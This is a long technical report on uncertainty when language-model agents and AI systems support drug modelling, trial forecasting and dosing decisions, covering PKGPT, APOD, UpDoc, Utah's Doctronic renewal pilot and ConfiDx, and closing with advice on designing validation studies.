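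To get a bootstrap interval, the modeller draws patients at random from the study, putting each one back, until the new data set is as large as the original. The modeller refits the model to the new data, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates. Every refit normally uses the same equations, so the interval reflects uncertainty from which patients happened to take part, but not from the choice of equations.

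A visual predictive check compares simulated concentrations with observed ones. The modeller simulates the study many times with the fitted model and plots bands for percentiles of concentration at each time, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. If the observed percentiles lie inside the bands, the model reproduces both the typical curve and the spread around it. The check can expose a wrong model structure, but two structures can pass it and still give different predictions for a higher dose or a kind of patient outside the study.

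Developers use these quantities to estimate risks. Suppose the drug becomes toxic above an exposure of 150 mg·h/L, and patients' exposures spread around 100 with a log-scale standard deviation σ. The chance that a patient passes the limit is

P(exposure > 150) = 1 − Φ(ln(150/100) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.30, the limit is 1.35 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance is about 9%.

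### Uncertainty that the agent adds

That 9% depends on the model's structure, the covariates, the handling of the data, and the code, all of which an agent may decide. Covariates are patient characteristics, such as weight or kidney function, that the model uses to explain why patients differ. A wrong choice early in the run affects the final model, whose standard errors can still be small.

Data handling includes decisions such as whether to count a concentration too low to measure as zero or as missing. Language models also extract data from medical records. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* found a calibration error of 0.278 in a language model's stated confidence about cancer patients' treatment histories. To bring the error rate among unreviewed patients down to 5%, clinicians had to review 63% of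 patients when they chose them by the model's stated confidence, and 42% when they used a calibrated score based on the evidence. Later analyses treat the remaining errors as correct data, so their standard errors don't account for them.

*APOD* (Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes drug and tumour models and fits them in Monolix. When the agent ran with three small open language models, 32% to 75% of the proposals contained invalid code and produced no estimates. These failures are easy to notice, so they are less dangerous than code that runs but contains the wrong equation. *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Tosca, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reviews an early test in which ChatGPT made numerical errors in basic pharmacokinetic tasks and gave different results for identical prompts.

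Suppose doubt about the structure widens the spread of predicted exposure from 0.30 to 0.45. The toxicity limit is then 0.90 standard deviations above the median prediction, and the chance of exceeding it doubles to about 18%. The chance rises because the developer is less sure of the typical patient's exposure, not because patients vary more.

### PKGPT and a human expert

PKGPT is an agent that automates population pharmacokinetic modelling in NONMEM. It uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to write the code, run it, read the results and revise the model. The agent first gets a basic model to run, then checks its structure, removes unsupported complexity, adjusts how the model describes variation between patients and tests covariates. A run takes 20 to 40 minutes, while an expert takes days to weeks.

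Kwack and colleagues ran it three times independently on each of three public data sets. They compared the best run with a model that a human expert had built separately from the same data. "Fit" in the table is NONMEM's objective function, which equals minus twice the log-likelihood up to a constant, so lower values mean a closer fit.

| Drug | Human expert | PKGPT's best run | PKGPT's other runs |
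|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, 32 patients | One compartment, delayed absorption, effect of weight; fit 294 | One compartment, no delay or covariates; fit 484 | Fits of 1,209 and 1,621, with unstable estimates |
| Theophylline, 12 patients | Clearance 0.0404 L/h/kg, volume 0.465 L/kg; fit 133 | Clearance 0.0399 L/h/kg, volume 1.29 L/kg; fit 166 | One with the same clearance, one with a clearance 60 times higher |
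| Tobramycin | Two compartments, effects of kidney function and weight; fit 173 | Two compartments, no covariates; fit 162 | One compartment in both |

PKGPT's estimate of theophylline's clearance nearly matches the expert's, but its estimate of volume does not, although Kwack and colleagues call the estimates nearly identical. The drug's half-life depends on both (0.693 × volume / clearance), and it is 8 hours with the expert's estimates and 22 hours with PKGPT's. A developer who used PKGPT's model would predict about the right total exposure but might space the doses much too far apart.

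For the antibiotic tobramycin, PKGPT fitted the data slightly more closely than the expert did, but it estimated the volume of the second compartment at 149 L, compared with the expert's 13.2 L. Tobramycin stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, so 10 to 15 L is plausible and 149 L is not. The blood samples probably contained too little information to determine this volume.

PKGPT also left out the effect of kidney function, although the kidneys remove tobramycin. In the expert's model, a patient with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min has a 22% higher exposure than one with 58 mL/min. PKGPT's model predicts the same typical exposure for both. Its unexplained spread in tobramycin clearance is 0.24, compared with 0.17 in the expert's model, probably in part because it omits kidney function. A developer who read the 0.24 as natural variation would not realize that a routine blood test could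 reduce some of the uncertainty.

The agent tested kidney function and weight, but neither improved the fit by the 3.84 points that a conventional 5% significance test requires. The expert used knowledge of the drug to decide which effects to consider. Kwack and colleagues partly blame their prompt, which told the agent to judge covariates by statistics alone.

NONMEM failed to calculate standard errors in at least six of the nine runs: all three on theophylline, the best one on tobramycin and the two unstable ones on warfarin. Most of PKGPT's models therefore lacked the usual measure of precision. PKGPT gives each model a quality score from 0 to 100, but the score covers only statistical properties such as convergence and stability, so the implausible tobramycin volume did not lower the score.

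The comparison covers three data sets, one human expert and one fairly small language model. The data sets are public and familiar to pharmacologists. If the language model's training data included analyses of them, the agent may do worse on a new drug.

### Averaging over repeated runs

Kwack and colleagues suggest comparing several runs and accepting a structure only if enough of them agree. A developer can also use the disagreement to estimate the wider spread:

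1. Run the agent many times from a fresh start, varying the language model and any debatable decisions about the data.
2. Remove models that an expert could not defend. Kwack and colleagues propose an expert review whenever standard errors fail, parameters are implausible, runs disagree on structure, or an established covariate is missing.
3. Merge duplicates and give each remaining model k a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1.
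4. Predict the exposure with each model, then average the predictions.

If model k predicts a typical log exposure mₖ with a spread σₖ, the combined spread is

σ² = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)²,

where m̄ is the weighted average of the mₖ. The first sum is the spread within the models and the second is the disagreement between them. Take three equally weighted models, each with a spread of 0.30:

| Model | Typical exposure (mg·h/L) | Chance of passing 150 |
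|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 0.3% |
| B | 100 | 9% |
| C | 151 | 51% |

The combined spread is 0.45, which gives the 18% above. Averaging the three models' risks directly gives 20%, which is more accurate because three separate models do not form a normal curve. But none of the models predicts a 20% risk. Half of all patients will exceed the limit if C is right, and hardly any will if A is right. The developer should look at all three figures, and a few extra blood samples at well-chosen times may show which model is right.

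A common choice of weights is wₖ ∝ exp(−BICₖ/2), where BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each parameter to the measure of fit. PKGPT's tobramycin model fitted 11.4 points better than the expert's, so on fit alone it would get about 300 times the weight despite its impossible volume. Implausible models therefore have to be removed before weighting. The number of runs that reach a model is not a good weight either, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

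Ferrara and colleagues measured how often this agreement is misleading. They simulated ten drug and five tumour data sets from known equations and ran APOD ten times on each, using Claude Opus 4.5. APOD found the right structure in 96% of runs, but correctly identified which parameters vary between patients in only 70%. For one two-compartment oral drug, all ten runs found the right structure, but nine misidentified which parameters vary. The runs would look reassuringly consistent, yet the variation between patients largely determines how many of them exceed a toxicity limit.

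Using several language models helps because they miss different structures. With other models, APOD's success rate on structure was 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16% to 40% for the three small open models. On one drug whose elimination slows at high concentrations, Gemini always found the right structure and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so repeating the GPT-5.6 Sol runs would not have added the missing candidate. The median APOD run with Claude took four minutes and cost $0.25 in language-model calls, so 20 runs would cost about $5.

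Averaging across runs captures uncertainty only in the choices that vary between them. APOD does not search for covariates, and the user fixes its measurement-error model, so the lack of covariates and the error model would be the same in every run. Parameter estimates can also be inaccurate when the model structure is right. In one test in *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026), an agent system chose the right equations for simulated data, but its parameter estimates were off by 15% on average and by up to 34%. Underestimating clearance by 34% would raise predicted exposure by about 50%.

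Predictions for new patients are a stronger test than agreement between runs. APOD found a model of platelet counts in 44 patients receiving a radioactive cancer drug. Ferrara and colleagues then used data from the first treatment cycle of 19 later patients to forecast each patient's lowest platelet count, and the 90% intervals contained all 19 results. Perfectly calibrated intervals would contain all 19 about 14% of the time, and the result is compatible with any true coverage rate above about 85%. The forecasts used one model structure with fixed population parameters, so the intervals did not include uncertainty about the structure or those parameters.

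The researchers also simulated other doses. For one patient, halving the dose from the second cycle lowered the predicted probability of a low platelet count from 0.94 to 0.59. The patient received the full dose, so there is no observed outcome to check the 0.59 against.

### Choosing which compounds to make

Earlier in development, agents propose and rank new compounds. *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MAGI on nine past projects, four each from GSK and Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. MAGI, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a starting compound, some measured analogues and a goal such as higher solubility. In each of five rounds, it shortlisted about five compounds, which it either designed itself or produced with REINVENT 4, an established molecule generator. The researchers withheld the projects' other measured compounds for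 comparison.

We cannot tell from the study whether the agent's ranking or stated confidence predicted measured results, because nobody made and measured the proposed compounds. A project counted as successful if a predictive model gave a proposal a good enough score. By that standard, the AstraZeneca project, three of the four GSK projects and two of the four Sanofi projects succeeded.

The researchers could check only the predictive models against real measurements. For compounds Sanofi made after the cut-off date, the rank correlation between predicted and measured potency was above 0.4 in three projects and about 0.31 in the fourth, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. An agent that relies on such predictions will often rank compounds in the wrong order, however well it reasons. The failed GSK project aimed for a solubility more than six times higher than any in the predictive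 model's training data.

Selecting the compounds with the best predicted scores favors those whose scores are too good. The model for log D, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat, had a typical error of 0.7 units. If 1,000 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the best score would seem about 2.3 units better than it was. One GSK project had a goal of 1.1 units, and REINVENT generated about 200,000 candidates for it. Similar compounds share errors, which reduces the effect, but a predicted success in such a large pool is still weak evidence that the compound would succeed.

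Four chemists could not distinguish MAGI's proposals from the project compounds better than chance, so the proposals looked realistic, but realistic compounds can still fail. The GSK compounds also appeared in papers from 2020 and 2021, so the language model's training data may have included them.

Calibration is easier to test on laboratory questions that already have answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from related experiments and asked how likely a new hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug raises a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

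The test may exaggerate this fault. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, but a model might reasonably assume that most drugs don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved calibration modestly but worsened discrimination. Training an open model to give accurate probabilities worked better, and the best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers left one of three areas of biology out of the training, the model stayed calibrated in that area but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Calibration was easier to carry over because half the hypotheses were true in all three areas.

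### Forecasts of targets, trials and approvals

A language model tested on past trials may have learned the results in training. *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval*, for example, tested whether GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini could predict US approval decisions from published reports of 208 cancer trials that began between 1990 and 2021. The models were told to use only the text, but this could not remove what they had learned in training, which probably included many of the decisions.

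*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measured how much prior knowledge of outcomes can inflate a model's scores. It trained two copies of a model on the same documents but revealed the outcomes of general forecasting questions to only one. The more outcomes that copy saw, the larger its advantage, especially on hard questions.

Search tools can also leak results. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, asked six open models which drug targets (the molecules, usually proteins, that drugs act on) would enter a first trial for a given disease in the following year. The models had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 without extra evidence and 0.72 to 0.78 with evidence dated before the decision. Counting each target's earlier trials for related diseases gave an AUROC of 0.75.

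When the models could use the newest evidence, the AUROC rose as high as 0.94. For most of the targets that entered a trial, that evidence included a record of the trial the models had to forecast. Siu and colleagues therefore recommend putting a date limit on the evidence as well as on the outcomes. The models answered without reasoning and had at most 70 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models might do better.

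Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of trial results directly in *CT Open*. They searched the web and medical databases to exclude any trial whose results had appeared before a cut-off date. In a manual check of 50 trials, the only doubtful case involved a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer, so guessing gives 50%. "Endpoint" questions ask whether a trial met a goal, and "superiority" questions ask whether the treatment was significantly better than the alternative.

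| Method | Endpoint, January 2025 cut-off | Endpoint, August 2025 cut-off | Superiority, January 2025 | Superiority, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72% | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 72% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 58% | 71% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 58% | 69% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.5's training data run to August 2025, so they could include results from the first set of questions but not the second. Wang and colleagues present the change in its rank between the two sets as an illustration of leakage. Its accuracy on endpoint questions fell by 22 points, but accuracy also fell by 19 points for GPT-5, which they do not mark as contaminated. The second set of endpoint questions was therefore probably harder for language models in general. Leakage should also have helped Claude on superiority questions in the first set, but it did better on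 those in the second. The changes in endpoint accuracy are also noisy, because there were only about 80 endpoint questions in the first set and 145 in the second.

Simple statistical methods, trained on thousands of older trials, matched or beat the language models on several measures. All these figures measure accuracy. Calibration results for language-model forecasts of whole trials are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns individual patients. In *TwinWeaver* (2026), a language model did well at ranking patients in two cancer trials by risk, but its Brier scores indicated that the probabilities needed correction.

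A test of trial forecasts should also measure discrimination. *DeepImagine* (2026) found that 50.45% of 14,451 recent phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials with posted results had missed their main objectives, so a constant 50% forecast would have been almost perfectly calibrated for them.

### Slow, few and selectively observed outcomes

A drug developer can wait years for a trial result to check a language model's forecast, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. Forecasts can be checked immediately against old trials, but the model may already have had access to the results. CT Open shortens the wait by collecting forecasts four times a year and scoring them on results that appear in the next three months. This works for trials that are nearly finished. But the forecast that matters most to a company comes before it pays for the trial, and checking that forecast still takes years.

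A calibration check is imprecise when there are few outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 trials a 70% chance of success, anything from 10 to 18 successes would be unremarkable. Measuring the true success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 trials given that 70% chance. A company with ten such results a year would need eight years, or longer if several of its drugs act on the same target and tend to fail together.

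The outcomes that become public are also not a random sample. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a language-model forecast of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision due on a weekend. The system estimated the probability of approval at about 58% and of rejection at about 35%. It also had to estimate whether anyone would announce the decision before the question closed, because companies tend to announce rejections later than approvals.

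Such delays can distort a calibration test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 drugs a 60% chance of approval, and the FDA approves 60 and rejects 40. If only half of the rejections are public when the tester counts, but all of the approvals are, then 60 of the 80 known decisions (75%) are approvals. The model seems underconfident by 15 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. The tester should wait until all 100 decisions are known or count the missing ones separately.

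When a team uses a model's forecasts to choose which compounds to make, the forecasts also determine which outcomes the team observes. If it makes only the 20 highest-ranked compounds out of 1,000, it never learns whether the low forecasts for the other 980 were correct. It could also make 20 compounds drawn at random from those 980 and give each a weight of 49 in the calibration test. Most of those 20 would probably fail, a significant but affordable expense in early research. No company would run phase 3 trials on randomly chosen drugs that it expected to fail, so low forecasts of trial success will remain largely unchecked.

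## How working systems divide a dosing decision between model, rules and clinician

Insulin dosing gives much faster feedback than drug development, because the next morning's glucose reading shows the effect of a new dose. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, uses this feedback to adjust insulin in small steps. Its language model talks to the patient but does not choose the dose, so nobody has to rely on the model's confidence in a dose.

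### UpDoc

FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in a letter dated 23 December. The company announced the clearance the following June and describes the app as the first medical-device software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model; both refer only to a "Conversation Service".

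The work has three parts:

1. A clinician sets the plan: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about low glucose, high glucose and symptoms.
2. The conversational component collects glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice or chat. Patients can also type their data or connect a glucose meter.
3. Fixed rules compute the next dose from the plan and the data.

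No adjustment can exceed 20% of the dose unless the clinician changes the setting. The dose can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. The app can also abstain without a confidence score. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That device was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients type their readings into. The FDA's decision summary lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The supporting evidence was software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. The FDA concluded that people could operate the app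 safely, but its summary doesn't report the number of participants or an error rate for spoken entries.

The clearance also lets the company make some changes without a new application, such as adding insulins, languages or ways of entering data. Every change must pass all its software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

### What fixed rules remove and what they leave

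A language model that chose doses could give different answers to the same question, or repeat the same wrong answer with great confidence. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, and a developer can check it against every combination of inputs that matters. The rule can still be consistently wrong if the clinician's plan is wrong, but the main new risk is that it receives the wrong data.

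In an invented example, a patient takes 30 units of insulin a day. The dosing plan cuts the dose by 20% after any fasting reading below 70 mg/dL and raises it by 10% when the average of the last three readings is above 130. The patient's first two readings are 140 and 138. On the third morning the patient says "sixty-two", but the app records 162. The average is now 147, so the rule raises the dose to 33 units. With the correct reading, it would have cut the dose to 24. The patient, whose glucose is already low, takes 38% more insulin than the plan specified.

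The 20% limit does not prevent this, because it restricts how far the new dose is from the current dose, not how far it is from the right dose. If the rule raises a dose by 20% when it should have cut it by 20%, both doses are within the limit, but the patient takes 50% more than the right dose.

If the app records 1% of spoken readings incorrectly, a patient who reports 50 readings over daily conversations has about a 40% chance of at least one error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer would again need 299 cases without a mistake, using test phrases that represent the accents and background noise of real homes.

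A confidence score is still useful here, but it should refer to the recorded value instead of the dose. Asking the patient to repeat a number takes a few seconds. If a wrong reading is 1,000 times as bad as a needless question, the app should ask whenever the probability that it heard correctly is below 99.9%. In practice, the app should read back every spoken value, unless a connected meter supplies the reading directly.

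Missed symptoms are harder to prevent. If a patient says "I was a bit off this morning", the conversational component has to recognise a possible symptom and ask about it. Otherwise, the lock never triggers and the record looks the same as a healthy patient's. The models that Handler and colleagues tested usually failed to ask such questions when a message sounded harmless.

### The Stanford trial

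The best clinical evidence for this arrangement comes from a trial of an earlier system, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics to voice software or usual care for eight weeks, with 16 in each group. The software ran on an Amazon smart speaker. Each day it asked about insulin use and fasting glucose, then told the patient what dose to take, following a protocol the patient's clinician had chosen.

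| Outcome | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| People who reached glucose control | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Insulin doses taken, from patients' logs | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

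The difference in glucose control is large, but with 16 people per group its 95% interval runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Glucose control also worsened under usual care, which may exaggerate the benefit. Patients in that group often left their logs incomplete, so they may have taken more doses than reported and had more than ten episodes of low blood sugar.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. But only 16 people used the software, so that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks, and the trial is far too small to establish safety.

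Frequent dose changes probably explain most of the benefit. The usual-care group averaged 1.3 clinic visits in eight weeks, which gave clinicians few chances to adjust the dose. The trial did not compare the voice software with an app that used the same rules and a keypad, so it is unknown how much the conversation contributed.

The trial's software was rule-based and contained no large language model. Sharif Vakili, one of the trial's authors, is now chief executive of UpDoc, which was founded three months after the trial ended, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). The trial is reasonable evidence that a clinician's protocol works better when someone or something applies it every day, but it does not show how accurately UpDoc's language model records what patients say. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance.

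### Prescription renewals in Utah

A programme in Utah gives the AI a larger role by letting a system run by the company Doctronic decide whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. They include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which the right dose can depend on kidney function. The state waived its own rules for the programme, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

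The system cannot start a drug or change a dose, but renewing an unsuitable dose is also a dosing error. An unchanged renewal would harm the 80-year-old in the medication review, whose kidney function had halved.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription, conflicting information, signs of a complication, or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not give values for those thresholds. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

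| | UpDoc | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the dose | The clinician's plan and fixed rules | The existing prescription |
| What the AI has to get right | What the patient reported | Whether renewal is still appropriate |
| Main triggers for human involvement | Symptoms outside the plan, repeated dose decreases | Conflicting records, complexity, possible complications, a request |
| Role of clinicians | Set the plan in advance and monitor the data | Review every renewal at first, then a sample |

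The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published descriptions of these phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, a much stricter requirement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a much weaker check, covering 10% of cases. If physicians found no harmful renewals in 1,000 reviews, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. If they found none in 100 reviews, the limit would be 3%.

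After seven months the programme was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72. The first physician agreed in about 66 of these and wanted more information in the other six.
- A second physician looked at those six and approved about four of them.
- The AI escalated 28. Physicians considered about 19 of these escalations appropriate and nine overly cautious.

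Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals on first review and 97% after the second. The higher figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overly cautious escalations by tuning the system to approve more medications. That will help only if the system can distinguish those nine cases from the 19 that did need a physician. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* lists complications and the need for new laboratory tests among the reasons for escalation. For missing tests, a simple rule that requires a recent result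 for certain drugs might work better than a general confidence score.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026), replying for the state, said that a physician reviews every refill in the first phase. That answers the concern for the first 250 patients, but not for the later phases, when the pharmacy gets the renewal before any physician sees it.

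*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own status report, covers about the first three months. It records no serious safety incidents and rates disagreements between the AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The report also states that there is no robust evidence of benefit yet.

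### ConfiDx

Both products rely on someone noticing when information is missing. ConfiDx is a set of language models built to do this for diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on hospital notes and the official diagnostic criteria for each disease. They hid some of the evidence in half of the notes so that the criteria were no longer met. The models were trained to give the most likely diagnosis, flag insufficient evidence and explain what was missing, but not to give a probability.

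Before this training, the best of the four models recognised only 6% of the notes with insufficient evidence. Afterwards, the models recognised 59% to 66%. The reported scores imply that roughly a quarter of the flags were false alarms. For diseases absent from the training data, the models recognised an average of 47% of incomplete notes. Real gaps may be harder to spot than those created by hiding sentences in an otherwise complete note.

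Zhou and colleagues then tested one version with clinicians on 200 notes. The clinicians gave their own diagnosis, the model received it, and the clinicians then saw the model's output. With this help they were 10.7% better at recognising insufficient evidence and 26.3% better at explaining it. Part of the gain may come from looking at the case a second time, an effect the study did not measure separately.

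The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, even though the model's disagreement was a good sign of error:

| | Clinicians right | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed | 148 | 10 |
| Model disagreed | 14 | 28 |

The clinicians were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases (67%) where the model disagreed with them, and in 10 of the 158 (6%) where it agreed. A clinician who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful still has to find the right one, and the model was little help with that. On these diseases, the ConfiDx models alone were right less than 30% of the time. In a clinic, the clinicians could have responded to the doubt by ordering another test, but in the experiment they had only the notes.

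### Whether reviewers catch confident errors

Plans for human oversight often rely on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes. If clinicians check less carefully when the model seems sure, their average catch rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes they will miss. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. If reviewers caught 90% of all the wrong answers, about 24 would remain. If they caught 90% of the less confident ones but only half of the confident ones, about 96 would remain.

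Those catch rates are invented, and there is little evidence for real ones. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the readers who overestimated a model's accuracy were mostly not experts in the subject. The ConfiDx study did involve clinicians, but they saw a flag and an explanation rather than a confidence score. Neither study compared clinicians who saw accurate scores, inflated scores or no scores on the same cases. That comparison would show how many more wrong answers clinicians accept when scores are inflated, and whether accurate scores make them reject more correct answers.

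Doctronic's results do not settle the question either, because its physicians judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the record would still look complete and the physician would probably agree. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch this kind of error. A reviewer with access to the patient's health record could check the AI's information against it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make such access a condition of the programme.

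Sampling weakens the check further. If physicians review a random 5–10% of renewals, a harmful renewal has at most a 10% chance of reaching a physician through the sample, however obvious the error is. The agreement also calls for a second language model to review every conversation, but that model may miss the same things as the first.

People can also reject advice without catching an error. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues in which 33 adults with type 1 diabetes used both a standard calculator and an AI system that adapted their mealtime insulin doses. They accepted 93.5% of the calculator's doses and 78.7% of the AI's, and their glucose control was no better with the AI. They may have rejected bad doses, or good ones because they did not trust the system. A study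 has to record whether each rejected dose was right to distinguish between these explanations.

The order of the steps may also matter. The clinicians in the ConfiDx study committed to a diagnosis before they saw the model's output, so a disagreement could alert them to their own mistakes. A physician who approves a renewal that an AI has already recommended may never form a separate opinion. Zhou and colleagues did not test showing clinicians the model's output first, but they suggest it for future work.

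## How to design a validation study

High agreement between physicians and an AI is weak evidence that the AI is safe, so a hospital needs a study that could expose the AI's errors. Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to propose antibiotic doses for adult inpatients. The system proposes a dose when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to the ward pharmacist. A drug company could follow the same steps for a model that extracts treatment histories from medical records, counting each patient's record as one case.

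### Fix the configuration

Before formal validation testing, the hospital should freeze everything that can change an answer, including the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and databases, the method for computing the confidence score, and the threshold. Even a later edit to the prompt requires new tests. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested one release of GPT-4o with fixed sampling settings, a fixed limit on answer length and a version-controlled prompt.

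Freezing the configuration does not guarantee repeatable answers. According to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), outputs can vary even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is zero.

### State the decision, the errors and the pass marks

The study protocol should state who acts on the output, which errors count as serious, and what results the system needs to pass. For antibiotic doses, a serious error might be a dose at least twice or at most half the right one, or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The pass marks could be:

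- serious errors in under 0.5% of answered cases, with 95% confidence
- coverage of at least 50%
- missed deferrals in under 5% of the cases that the system should refuse, with 95% confidence
- accuracy within three percentage points of average stated confidence among answered cases

A missed deferral is an answer to a case that the system should have passed to a person. The system has to meet all four marks, because it could meet some of them by answering almost no cases. If the hospital chose the marks after seeing the results, it could always find a set that the system meets.

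### Keep three sets of cases apart

The hospital needs one set of cases for tuning the prompt, a calibration set for adjusting scores and setting the threshold, and a test set. All of a patient's records should go into the same set, because two notes about one patient often have the same answer. The test cases should be the most recent, since the system will work on future patients. If the system fails the test and the team changes the prompt in response, the team needs new test cases.

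Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed this plan in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Their agent, which runs on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, gathers a patient's history and test results and then submits a diagnosis. The same model then scores whether the evidence is sufficient, without seeing the diagnosis or the reasoning.

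The researchers randomly split 551 cases of common acute illnesses into 300 for calibration and 251 for testing. They used the calibration cases to set a threshold that accepted the top-scoring half, and certified it only if they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses were right. If one run per case failed this check, they tried the consensus of five runs, and if that failed too, every case went to a clinician. They then applied the threshold, unchanged, to the test cases. They repeated this procedure over 200 random splits, and accuracy on the accepted test cases reached 95% in 198 of them. When they instead searched the calibration cases for the threshold with the highest coverage, the system met the target on the test cases much less often.

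### Draw cases from the intended setting

The main test set should consist of consecutive cases from the wards that will use the system, with missing results, typing errors and contradictions left in. Hand-picked cases give misleading figures for coverage and errors. The hospital also needs a second set of cases that the system should refuse, such as patients with no recent kidney result or with two conflicting weights. It should report the results for this set separately, because adding these cases to the main set would change the coverage and the error rate.

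Missing information can greatly reduce accuracy even among the cases with the highest scores. Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on the records of 181 patients with one of two types of liver cancer. Among the top-scoring half, 98.9% of diagnoses were right with complete records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions, and 84.6% without any imaging. With incomplete records, their procedure nearly always deferred every case, but it had been calibrated on records that lacked the same information. A hospital that calibrates on complete records can't count on the procedure to defer cases with missing information.

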